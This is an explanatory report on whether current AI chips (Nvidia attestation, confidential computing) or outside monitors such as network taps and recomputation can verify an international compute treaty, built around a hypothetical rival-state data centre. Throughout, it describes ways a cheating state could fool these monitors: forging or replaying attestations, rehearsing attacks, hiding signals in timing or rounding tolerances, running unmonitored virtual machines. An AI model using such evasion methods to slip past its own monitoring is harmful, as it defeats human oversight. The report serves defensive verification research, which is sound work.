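# Can current AI chips support remote verification of international agreements, or is new secure hardware needed?

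## What remote verification asks of an AI chip

Remote verification means checking how another party uses its computers, or where they are, mainly through evidence sent from the site rather than inspectors on it. States that agree to limit artificial intelligence would want to check AI chips this way. These are processors built for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Chips are a natural thing to count because training a leading model takes thousands of them for months. Electricity has too many other uses to serve as the measure, and data and algorithms take up too little space, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed.

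*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares inspections with remote verification as ways to establish where chips are. Inspectors could start at once, counting chips and setting up cameras, but only if the host state lets them into its data centres. Chips that send proof of their own location would spare the host those visits, but they need more advanced technology.

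The rule being verified is often a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

The case that follows is hypothetical, because the United States and China have made no such agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that their September 2026 summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a date for further talks, while President Trump said that his country would not be "putting on brakes". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written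 statement from the talks included this.

### A declared data centre of 10,000 chips

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to declare any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP. State A has a declared data centre with 10,000 AI chips. It tells B that the site only runs finished models for users (inference) and trains nothing. B wants to check whether this is true.

The numbers come from Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She takes the 10^24 figure from MIRI's proposed treaty, which has a full example text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the whole site performs 10^19 and could cross the threshold in about 28 hours. A could also use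 99 per cent of the site legitimately and divert the remaining 100 chips, which would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. Gloria Z calls her own version of this calculation very rough, and real chips rarely run at full speed, so the true time would be longer. Even so, B has to be able to detect the diversion of a hundredth of the site's work.

Baker and colleagues use terms from computer security for the two parties. State A, the prover, owns and runs the chips and claims to be complying with the agreement, and State B, the verifier, checks that claim. An international body could also be the verifier.

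### Features that could supply the evidence

When a chip powers on, it runs a chain of small programs, each of which loads the next, until the full system software is in place. Secure boot is meant to let the chip start only with approved system software, by requiring a valid digital signature before the next program runs. The chip's maker normally approves the software, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a verifier. Control over system software matters because the software can constrain everything the chip does afterwards. Nvidia once sold graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could detect that the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats those cards as the closest precedent for chips that flag forbidden AI training. B might insist that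 A's 10,000 chips run system software that logs every job.

B also needs to know, from another country, that A's chips are running the approved software. The feature for this is attestation, which provides a report of the hardware and software in use, signed with a key held in the chip. B can check the signature instead of taking A's word.

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it should keep out even the hardware's owner, and names Nvidia's H100 as an AI chip with one built in. Confidential computing is the commercial use of these environments, together with attestation, to protect data while a machine is processing it. For example, it lets a hospital rent a cloud company's servers without letting the company see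 patient records.

B could use confidential computing to check A's declarations while A keeps its model secret. The declarations would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which are what A least wants a rival to have. A and B could agree on a test program, and A could read its code beforehand. The program could then examine A's model in isolation and release only a pass or a fail. B would get a signature confirming that the agreed program produced the result.

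All of this assumes that A has not interfered with the chip. Hardware can be tamper-proof, which prevents interference, or tamper-evident, which means that interference leaves traces. Baker and colleagues require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, so that A could not practically disable it in secret. They treat tamper-proofing and confidential computing as desirable but not required.

### Four checks

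Trustworthy reports from some chips do not establish that A keeps the agreement. Wasil and colleagues considered two kinds of violation, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Baker and colleagues divide the problem more finely. States first declare their large collections of chips and what they use them for, and the verifier must then establish four things.

1. The declared work happened as claimed. If A's log has a certain model answering users' requests all Tuesday, B checks that this model did that work. A cheat might inflate the entry for an innocent job to cover hours spent on training.
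2. The declared work has the required properties. A could be entirely honest about what it ran and still be in breach, for example by openly deploying a model without a required approval and hoping that B fails to notice.
3. Known data centres do nothing else. The 100 diverted chips belong here: every entry in A's log is true, and the log is incomplete.
4. No hidden data centres exist. This includes large numbers of chips scattered over many small sites.

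If all four hold, then A cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. If A does cheat, it will target the check that is easiest to beat, so B's chance of catching it is about that of the weakest check. If B would catch a false log 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, its overall chance of catching A is close to 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues note that small violations can also add up. A could do part of a forbidden run on spare capacity at the declared site and the rest at a hidden one, keeping each part under the threshold. The researchers suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each check.

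The chip features help with some of these checks more than others. Secure boot and attestation help most directly in checking whether the declared work took place, and confidential computing is suited to testing models and data. To confirm that a data centre does nothing else, B needs an account of all its chips at all times. Chips in a hidden data centre send B nothing unless they have a built-in way to report and A has failed to switch it off.

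There is a mismatch of scale too. Baker and colleagues wrote for activities that occupy thousands of chips over multiple months. The diversion in the running case needs 100 chips for about four months, which is well below that, and they warn that methods based on random sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. A threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP therefore demands much more precise evidence than the RAND framework sets out to provide. (Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at around 10^25.)

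### The dishonest cloud operator and the state

Chip makers developed confidential computing to protect cloud customers from a cloud operator who might cheat for commercial gain. The main threat is an administrator with full control of the machine's software. A rogue employee might also gain physical access to the hardware, but locked cages and security cameras normally deter this, and the operator has a business reason to maintain them. The chip's maker is a third party with little to gain from helping either side.

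In the running case, State A is the suspect, and it owns the cages and the cameras. It holds the chips for years and can take some of them apart in a laboratory. It may also have influence over the company that made them, through law, money or its intelligence services. Some attacks are already known to work on commercial designs, including physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which recover protected data from indirect traces such as timing or power use. Gloria Z treats these attacks as in scope for a treaty, and adds that makers have little commercial reason to harden their products against adversaries this extreme.

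The purpose of an attack also changes. A cloud operator who breaks into a customer's protected environment gets that customer's data, but State A already has its own data. It would attack its own chips to obtain the signing key, or to change what the chips measure, so that a false report passes B's checks. A leak that a cloud provider could patch might, under a treaty, let A forge reports for as long as B accepted them.

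B is not a neutral auditor either. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by the MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, uses a worst-case threat model in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies. The verifier in this model is another such bloc, which hopes to use the inspection system to steal the prover's models. The hardware that produces the evidence has to convince B without giving B's spies access to A's data centre.

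### The cheat who must not be caught

Cankaya thinks imperfect security can be enough against an opponent like this, and draws on a model from cryptography. Cryptographers had traditionally designed protocols for two types of opponent. Semi-honest parties follow the rules but try to learn more than they should. Malicious parties will do anything, and protocols that withstand them are inefficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added an intermediate type, the covert party, which is willing to cheat in any way it can as long as it isn't caught. They thought such parties were common in business, politics and diplomacy.

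Their definition allows some cheating to go undetected. It sets a number ε between 0 and 1, the deterrence factor, and requires that if a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε × p. One of their protocols shows why this takes less work. One party sends several scrambled copies of the circuit the two will compute, and the receiver opens all but one to check that the sender built them honestly. A sender who rigs one copy escapes detection only if that copy stays closed. With three copies, and a comparable precaution for the inputs, ε is one half; with ten it is about nine tenths. B could apply the same idea to A's data centre by rerunning randomly chosen declared jobs on other chips, a method known as recomputation.

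Carried over to a treaty, the rule is that cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

B becomes more likely to detect the diversion the longer its checks continue. If the checks have only a 3 per cent chance of exposing the 100 diverted chips on any given day, the chance of at least one detection over 116 days is 1 − 0.97^116, or about 97 per cent.

That calculation treats each day as an independent chance of detection, which is the argument's weakest point. Cankaya concedes that a state can rehearse attacks in secret on a replica of the monitored site and use only those that have proved reliable. A forged signature that passes one day will probably pass the next. B then has closer to one independent chance than 116, and its probability of detecting the cheating falls back to 3 per cent. Cankaya proposes several different layers of detection,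 all of which the attacker must beat at every attempt. This is a reason for B not to rely on a single feature of a single chip.

The other side of the inequality depends on politics. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty for being caught has to exceed ten times the gain, and a state that expects a secret training run to give it a decisive advantage may not be deterred by any penalty B can impose. The penalty also depends on whether others believe B. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that in the original model the honest party can detect cheating but cannot prove it to others. Later versions let it generate a proof that any third party can check. Even a clear mismatch in the records may have an innocent cause. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and wants the two states to agree in advance on a procedure for deciding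 between malfunction and malice, since a treaty in which B treats every glitch as a breach would soon collapse.

Under the covert model, the chip needs less protection against tampering. A cheat who fears exposure has reason to avoid leaving traces, so tamper-evident hardware may be enough. But somebody has to look for the traces, and Baker and colleagues accept that without tamper-proofing this requires random inspections. Some of the verification would then no longer be remote.

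Researchers differ on where B's evidence should come from. Some would start with the chips already in data centres, and according to an article in Lawfare, confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started with verification". Cankaya and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead propose treating those chips as untrusted and watching them from outside with network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing between machines. A third option is to build new secure hardware for the purpose. Baker and colleagues list the work this would require, including openly published, heavily vetted designs that the makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt.

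## The case for starting with chips already in use

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can already sign reports about the software they run, and several companies sell services that depend on such reports. A verifier could ask for the same evidence. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that companies and governments can build a first verification system from existing technology, while a more complete one will take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. His argument depends on how hard it is for a chip's owner to fake a report.

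### From power-on to a signed report

Suppose State A's data centre has 10,000 chips, and State B wants to know what one of them, an Nvidia H100, is running. The evidence begins to form when the chip powers on. The chip contains a root of trust, a fixed component on which every later check depends. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that the chip loads only firmware (its low-level software) that Nvidia has signed, and that the hardware then blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.

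The chip also measures its firmware as it starts, by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. In the general design that Gloria Z describes, the processor combines each new hash with the value already in a register. If the register holds r and the next program is p, the new value is H(r, H(p)), where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program in the sequence, and later software can add to the record but cannot return it to an earlier value. Secure boot alone does not rule out an old firmware version with a known flaw, because that version still carries a valid Nvidia signature, but B can see from the measurement which version the chip loaded.

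To sign this record, the chip needs a key that A does not have. According to a 2023 white paper from Nvidia, the company burns a private key into fuses in each H100 during manufacture, keeps the matching public key and destroys its own copies of the private one. It also issues a certificate confirming that it made that chip. At each full reset, the chip generates a separate attestation key to sign reports, and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. B can therefore trace a report back through the attestation key and the fused key to Nvidia.

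A party might still save a report from a day when the chip ran approved software and resend it every day afterwards. To prevent this, the verifier generates a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the report before signing. A saved report would contain the wrong nonce. Nvidia's checking service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses it for the same chip.

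The service then confirms that the certificates lead back to Nvidia, that Nvidia has not revoked any of them and that the signature is valid. It also compares the chip's measurements with those expected for that GPU model and driver version. A site without an internet connection can run the check locally, though its list of revoked certificates may be out of date. B would probably want to run the check itself, since otherwise it would learn only that Nvidia's service had approved the report. The certificates and expected measurements would still come from Nvidia, so B would have to trust the company either way.

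The GPU also depends on the server's general-purpose processor, the CPU, for data and instructions. If A controlled the software on the CPU, it could obtain a valid report from the GPU and then run forbidden work on that GPU. The server therefore needs an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system in an isolated and encrypted part of memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the result as one protected domain covering both processors. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU establish a shared key, using a method that keeps it secret even if A intercepts their messages, and encrypt the traffic between them. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the company's service checks the CPU's measurements together with the GPU's report.

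The owner of a secret releases it to the machine only after this joint check passes. In a commercial cloud, the secret is often the key that decrypts a customer's model. Under a treaty, it could be the key that decrypts B's test of a model. Harack points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a prover who has seen the questions can prepare a model to pass. B could therefore send its test to A's data centre in encrypted form and release the key once the machine had shown that it was running the program both states had approved.

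The check typically happens once, when the workload starts, so it adds no delay to later requests but gives B no record of the jobs that follow.

### Certificates for individual jobs

To check A's log, B needs to link a particular result to a particular model. A workload certificate is a signed record of which model, code and data a chip used to produce a result, and is meant to provide this link. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that issues these certificates for large language models, using an Intel processor and one H100. They call the technique property attestation.

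A request to PAL\*M specifies an operation, such as fine-tuning a model or answering a question, along with the inputs and a fresh challenge. Software in the confidential virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them. It then runs the operation, using the GPU if necessary, and hashes the outputs. The Intel processor signs a report containing the operation, the challenge and the hashes. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation.

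When a model M answers a question q with r, for example, the certificate contains the claim that r = M(q) and the hashes h(q), h(M) and h(r). It also contains a hash of the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. B can compare h(M) with the hash of the model A declared, without seeing the model. B can also link certificates. If a fine-tuning certificate lists h(M) as its output and a later certificate lists the same h(M) for the model that answered a user, B knows which fine-tuning run produced that model.

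Training data are harder to certify, because they often do not fit into protected memory. The training software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and A controls the disk. A could present one dataset for measurement and supply another during training. PAL\*M therefore measures each record at the moment of use, and combines the results in a multiset hash, which does not depend on the order of reading. If training reads each of n records once, the hash is

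h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n),

where dᵢ is record number i and the multiplication is modulo a very large prime. Training can read record 3 before record 1 and still reach the same product. If A replaces a record, one factor changes and the product no longer matches. Including the record's number prevents a subtler trick, in which A's disk returns records in an order chosen to bias the model. A disk that supplied record 3 when the software requested record 2 would contribute h(d₃, 2), which does not belong in the product.

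The system slows short jobs much more than long ones, in proportion to their length. With the data on disk, training GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes instead of 401. A single question to a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters took 43 seconds instead of 15, with about 27 seconds spent on hashing. A session of 50 questions needed only about a second more hashing than the single question, and took 256 seconds instead of 227, or 13 per cent longer. The paper's abstract reports an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations, but that figure is the extra time as a share of the total, including the overhead. Even on that measure, the paper's table shows 11.4 per cent for the 50-question session.

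PAL\*M's assumptions are closer to the treaty case than those of ordinary confidential computing, because the suspect is the prover, who controls the host machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues used the Tamarin Prover, a verification tool, to show that such a prover cannot forge or replay a certificate without detection. That result assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as intended and excludes physical attacks, which State A would have years to attempt. The paper also leaves certificates for distributed training to future work, but a treaty would mainly concern training runs spread across thousands of chips.

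### Pilots and commercial services

Harack describes a demonstration of confidential AI evaluation by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect the code before running it on private data from multiple organisations, without revealing those data to each other. Harack thinks AI companies and oversight bodies could use this approach at scale today. The demonstration supports his view that the procedure works, but the participants were cooperating and had no evident reason to attack the hardware, so it is weak evidence of how well the procedure would work in State A's data centre.

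Commercial services have a longer record of use. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already run private AI services built around confidential virtual machines, according to Gloria Z. The aim is to prove to users that the company cannot read their requests. Before sending anything, the user's app obtains and checks an attestation from the server, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected machine. The check is meaningful only if the company also lets outsiders examine the measured software, for instance by publishing its code or keeping a public log of releases.

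A treaty auditor could follow almost the same steps as the user's app. Gloria Z suggests adding an audit function to the software, which would record the computing resources each job used and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. The auditor would check that the approved software was running, without needing to read anyone's conversations. The software could also require every request to pass through a safety filter.

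These services have also exposed practical problems that would arise under a treaty. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed one of them, incomplete measurement, in its audit of WhatsApp's design. A program's behaviour can depend on settings and start-up options, and if the measurement leaves these out, an operator can change what the program does without changing its hash. Tinfoil addresses this with a small program that runs first. It enforces a configuration file that the measurement covers, obtains attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. B would need a similar arrangement and could copy an existing one.

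### Which chips have the feature

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three chip generations that support confidential computing: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper includes the H100, and Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also give the firmware versions that enable the feature on the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Rival states may therefore both own chips that can attest. The A100, from the generation before Hopper, cannot produce the same evidence because Nvidia introduced the on-chip root of trust and measured start-up with Hopper.

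The protection has broadened with each generation. A Hopper server can place either one GPU or all eight in a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia explains that attestation in the eight-GPU mode covers the GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but Nertney and Mandakolathur note that data pass between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts the data passing between GPUs. Its attestation procedure for a single GPU is identical to Hopper's, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, so a verifier could use the same tools for both. Rubin extends the protection from a server to a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection inside the rack.

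The evidence for other makers' AI chips is much thinner:

- AMD's server CPUs can run confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia's GPUs can work with them. This does not establish that AMD's own AI accelerators can attest. VentureBeat calls AMD's Helios system an open-standards alternative to Nvidia's rack, which falls well short of a documented attestation procedure.
- Google has mentioned protected environments on its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, in describing its private AI service. That is Gloria Z's second-hand account, and it leaves open whether an outside verifier could obtain a signed report from a TPU.
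- Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves, a trusted execution environment for programs on its cloud servers. Support on its Trainium AI chips would be a separate feature, and remains unestablished.
- Huawei's Ascend chips are the most important uncertainty for an agreement with China. Until Huawei documents an equivalent feature, a verifier should not assume that they have one.

An agreement based on attestation might therefore cover the Nvidia chips in a country and miss a growing domestic supply.

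### What confidential mode costs

If confidential computing made chips much slower, owners would have a legitimate reason to refuse it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured its effect on the speed of one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They ran the same work with it on and off and kept everything else the same.

| Work | Cost of confidential mode |
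|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | under 1% less output |
| Inference on four GPUs, adapted software | about 1.5% less output |
| Inference on eight GPUs, adapted software | about 3% less output |
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | about 10–13% more time |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

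In confidential mode, the GPU's calculations run at almost their normal speed. The delays occur where data or instructions pass between components and need encryption. Each instruction the CPU submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and generating text can require well over a hundred submissions per step. In a test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode raised the time for a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the submissions, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. Unmodified software also makes the GPU wait while results travel back to the CPU, but Asad and Grunseid removed most of that delay by changing the software.

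Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduces the bandwidth of those links by about 10 to 18 per cent, and software cannot remove this loss. The loss slows training more than inference because chips exchange results constantly during training.

Nvidia's own test, on the related B300, had broadly similar results. Output fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the length and number of requests, although the company advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be useful.

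Losing around 3 per cent of output to encryption seems tolerable for State A's data centre, which claims to do only inference. But that loss equals the output of 300 of the 10,000 chips, and it varies by several percentage points with the type of request. State B therefore could not tell from a shortfall in the site's total output whether A had diverted 100 chips or the shortfall was a normal effect of encryption.

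The overhead for a very large training run is unknown, since both tests used a single server. In confidential mode, GPUs on the tested system cannot exchange data directly with the network card, so data sent to another server must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make some multi-server arrangements harder, but did not measure the effect. A newer standard called TDISP, which brings devices directly into the protected environment, could allow direct exchange once the CPU, GPU and network card all support it. Until someone measures a run across many servers, there is no good basis for telling a state that the overhead of attested frontier training would be only 10 per cent.

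### Why its supporters would begin here

Harack's strongest argument is that software can learn less about unrelated matters than a human inspector would. An inspector in A's data centre may see things that have nothing to do with the agreement and will remember them, while a test program agreed in advance can be written to keep and send only its result. Confidential computing could also let outside evaluators check a model's training data and weights, whereas now they can usually only send it questions and read its answers.

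Gloria Z adds that customers of private AI services pay for solutions to problems a treaty must also solve. A company selling such a service has to convince customers that it is private, although they did not write its software and cannot visit its servers. An auditor is in roughly the same position. The company therefore has to protect models too large for a single protected chip, and let others check its software without revealing trade secrets. Commercial use also gives security researchers years to attack the systems and makers time to repair them. Persuading companies to extend a profitable product seems easier than persuading them to install something that only an inspector wants.

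However, customers and treaty verifiers have partly different needs. A customer wants to know that a protected machine handled one conversation, while B needs an account of every chip in the building, including those that serve no customers. Few customers would pay for that. Gloria Z accepts that a server could run a second, unmonitored virtual machine beside the one that B checks. She also expects companies to neglect tedious security work, for example by ignoring revoked keys or replacing a real check with one that checks nothing. As an adversary, she says, she would look for such lapses first. She is confident that security is improving, but she does not claim that today's products would withstand an attack by a state.

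Harack thinks confidential computing is probably adequate for work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but he would not assume that it can protect state secrets. He thinks it might be foolish to bet against the United States or China if either made a serious effort to break current versions. Starting with chips already in use is therefore easier to defend for companies, their auditors and national AI institutes than for two hostile governments.

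For the harder case, he proposes a secure neutral data centre that both states would oversee. A's chips would produce cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints that identify the data in a job without revealing them. A would later bring the data to the neutral site, where a program would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints and check whether they complied with the agreement. Sensitive tests would run on machines that neither state controlled alone. But the fingerprints would still come from hardware in A's possession, so B would have to trust that A had not falsified or omitted any.

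## The case for monitoring chips from outside

Some researchers propose collecting the evidence with separate devices on the cables and power lines around State A's AI chips, so that State B would not have to trust the chips.

The main argument for monitoring chips from outside is that a separate device can specialise in security. On-chip verification uses the same chip to run the work and to check it. Baker and colleagues note that making such a chip more secure might mean delaying it, replacing it or changing its supply chain. A monitoring device does not have to be fast at AI, so its designers can keep it simple. B can get it from suppliers B trusts, and technicians can attach it to servers already in use. Fixing a flaw in the device should also cost less than replacing the AI chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. They acknowledge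 that dedicated security hardware has a poor record too, but expect the problems with suppliers, incentives and complexity to be smaller.

These additions, known as retrofits, also depend less on who made the AI chip. They might cover Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend, for which B cannot rely on attestation. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests outside measures for chips without built-in security, but leaves open whether they would always work.

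### Following one request through Cankaya's design

Cankaya's working paper sets out a full system of this kind. The system needs evidence that identifies every forward pass (each run of data through a model), because totals such as the FLOP used in training would show too little about which models A runs and what it uses them for.

Suppose A's 10,000 chips sit in pods of a few hundred. The chips in a pod exchange data over fast internal links, and the pod communicates with the outside over a slower optical link. When a user sends a document to be summarised, it enters the pod over the optical link, and the summary returns over the same link. The design assumes that no data can enter or leave the pod by any other route, which depends on physical guarding.

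A network tap that nobody can reprogram copies all the traffic on the link and hashes each group of packets, without working out where the user's request begins or ends. B receives the hashes but none of the data. A also receives the hashes and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Instead, A and B each note when the hashes arrive. A keeps the data and writes a manifest, which might state that a certain series of hashes covers the summary sent to this user.

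The hashes commit A to one record, because finding different data with the same hashes is practically impossible. Weeks later, B picks some hashes at random, including those for the summary, and sends its challenge over a one-way link to a closed auditing environment inside A's data centre. A must then supply the original traffic, the matching manifest entries and technical details such as the software version.

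The environment contains at least three separate computing systems, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the request and reruns it on the declared model. If the result matches the recorded summary, other software checks whether the agreement permits this model and this use. The systems then compare their verdicts, and only a verdict they all agree on leaves the environment. For a job with no problems, that verdict may consist only of the hashes B challenged.

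A has failed outright if it cannot produce data that match the hashes. A rerun with a different result is harder to interpret, because A may have misdescribed the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three systems disagree, they send out no verdict and the states investigate. B's system could cause a disagreement on purpose to signal one bit of secret information, so the two states would agree beforehand on how many disagreements to tolerate.

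B can also re-analyze old records as its software improves. If A cheats, it therefore has to avoid detection by future tools as well as current ones, for as long as it must keep the data.

The taps are meant to catch hidden work when its results leave the pod. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* aims to prevent A from smuggling those results out through the tapped wires. Radio waves and power lines could still carry some data. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each would take about four years to send out. Plain text could be sent at roughly 20 words a second, so the limit is a better defence against secret training than against secret use of a model.

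### Why neither state has to trust the other's electronics

B's tap would sit in A's data centre and read A's secrets, which A would normally refuse to allow. Cankaya's solution is a design in which both states have to trust only parts that contain no digital logic. One such part is the fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is a set of glass strands fused together so that light entering one leaves through several. Both states can examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

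A splitter on the tap's output gives A an exact copy of everything the tap sends to B. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that this allows the tap to use processors only B trusts, because A can work out what the tap should have sent and compare that with the copy. B relies on the tap because B supplied it.

A dishonest tap might still send the correct bits but hide a message in their timing or in the wavelength of the light. To prevent this, A passes the hashes through its own equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on at different times. That equipment could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the equipment's output to B's tap for checking.

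The auditing environment's task is harder because rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips that neither state can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer supervise these chips. The computer gives the AI chip only the inputs of A's job, then compares the chip's output with A's claimed output itself. A corrupted AI chip cannot fake a match because it never receives the claimed output.

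Only one side therefore has to trust each digital part. This would avoid a problem in nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The cross-checks work only if the systems don't share a weakness. If A's, B's and the third party's computers all contained the same flawed component, an attacker could corrupt all three and make them give the same false verdict.

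### Cost and sampling

Cankaya's design requirements are that the retrofit cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally below 1 per cent, and take weeks or months to deploy. Companies have some relevant experience. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network, and telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. But Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does the high-speed hashing a treaty would need.

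Random sampling should keep the cost of checking low. If a fraction p of A's records is false and B checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, B needs 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 per cent are false, it needs about 3,000. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a site ten times larger needs no more checks for the same chance. If A used false records to cover for its 100 diverted chips, and these made up 1 per cent of the total, B could expect to find one quickly. But the formula assumes that B recognises every false record it checks. If B recognised only half of them, it would need about 600 checks for the same 95 per cent chance.

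Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, which would let A show mathematically that a certain model produced an answer, without revealing the model to anyone. This would make the auditing environment unnecessary. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, B could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's work was non-compliant, even at a site with 200,000 GPUs. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce the rounding errors of a real GPU, which matter for recomputation in general.

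### Can another computer reproduce the answer?

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. A machine that kept three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. GPUs split long sums into parts and can combine them in different orders, so a rerun may differ slightly from the original even if A is honest. If B accepts approximate matches, A could hide a message or some extra work in the differences B allows.

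One response is to measure how large the honest differences usually are. *DiFR* (2025) used this approach to detect whether a provider had secretly replaced a model with a cheaper version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Within 300 tokens (pieces of words) of output, its test achieved an AUC above 0.999, meaning that it would rank a dishonest example as more suspicious than an honest one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Compressing a whole model is a large change, though, and a short message hidden in the output might be much harder to detect.

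How well recomputation detects smaller manipulations depends on the number format. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested recomputation for fine-tuning and inference. For inference in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the differences between recorded and recomputed values were so large that an attacker could exploit them, and the check gave no meaningful guarantee. A 32-bit format reduced these differences by three to four orders of magnitude but takes up twice as much memory.

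More recent work suggests that B may not have to accept any tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several families of open models on rented Nvidia GPUs, typically with 10,000-token prompts. Repeated runs matched in every bit as long as the GPU model, the software, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Different GPUs of the same model also gave identical results. The only randomness came from software for certain compressed models, which added partial results in whatever order they arrived, and changing one software component removed it.

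B might not need the same GPU as A. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, including the A100 and H100. For functions such as exponentials, which GPUs approximate in hardware, the program looks up the GPU's exact answer in a stored table. It correctly predicted every bit of the intermediate results in Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Earlier work had obtained repeatable results across batch sizes with special software that reduced throughput by about 20 per cent. In Cankaya's method, A runs its normal software and records the batch size for each forward pass, since the other conditions rarely change.

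This is good evidence that B can demand exact matches for inference, at least on Nvidia chips with known software. It does not show that doing so is practical for the largest models. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip takes on the order of 10,000 times as long as running it, so one second of work would take almost three hours. Cankaya's program imitates only the arithmetic and may be faster, but it is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed.

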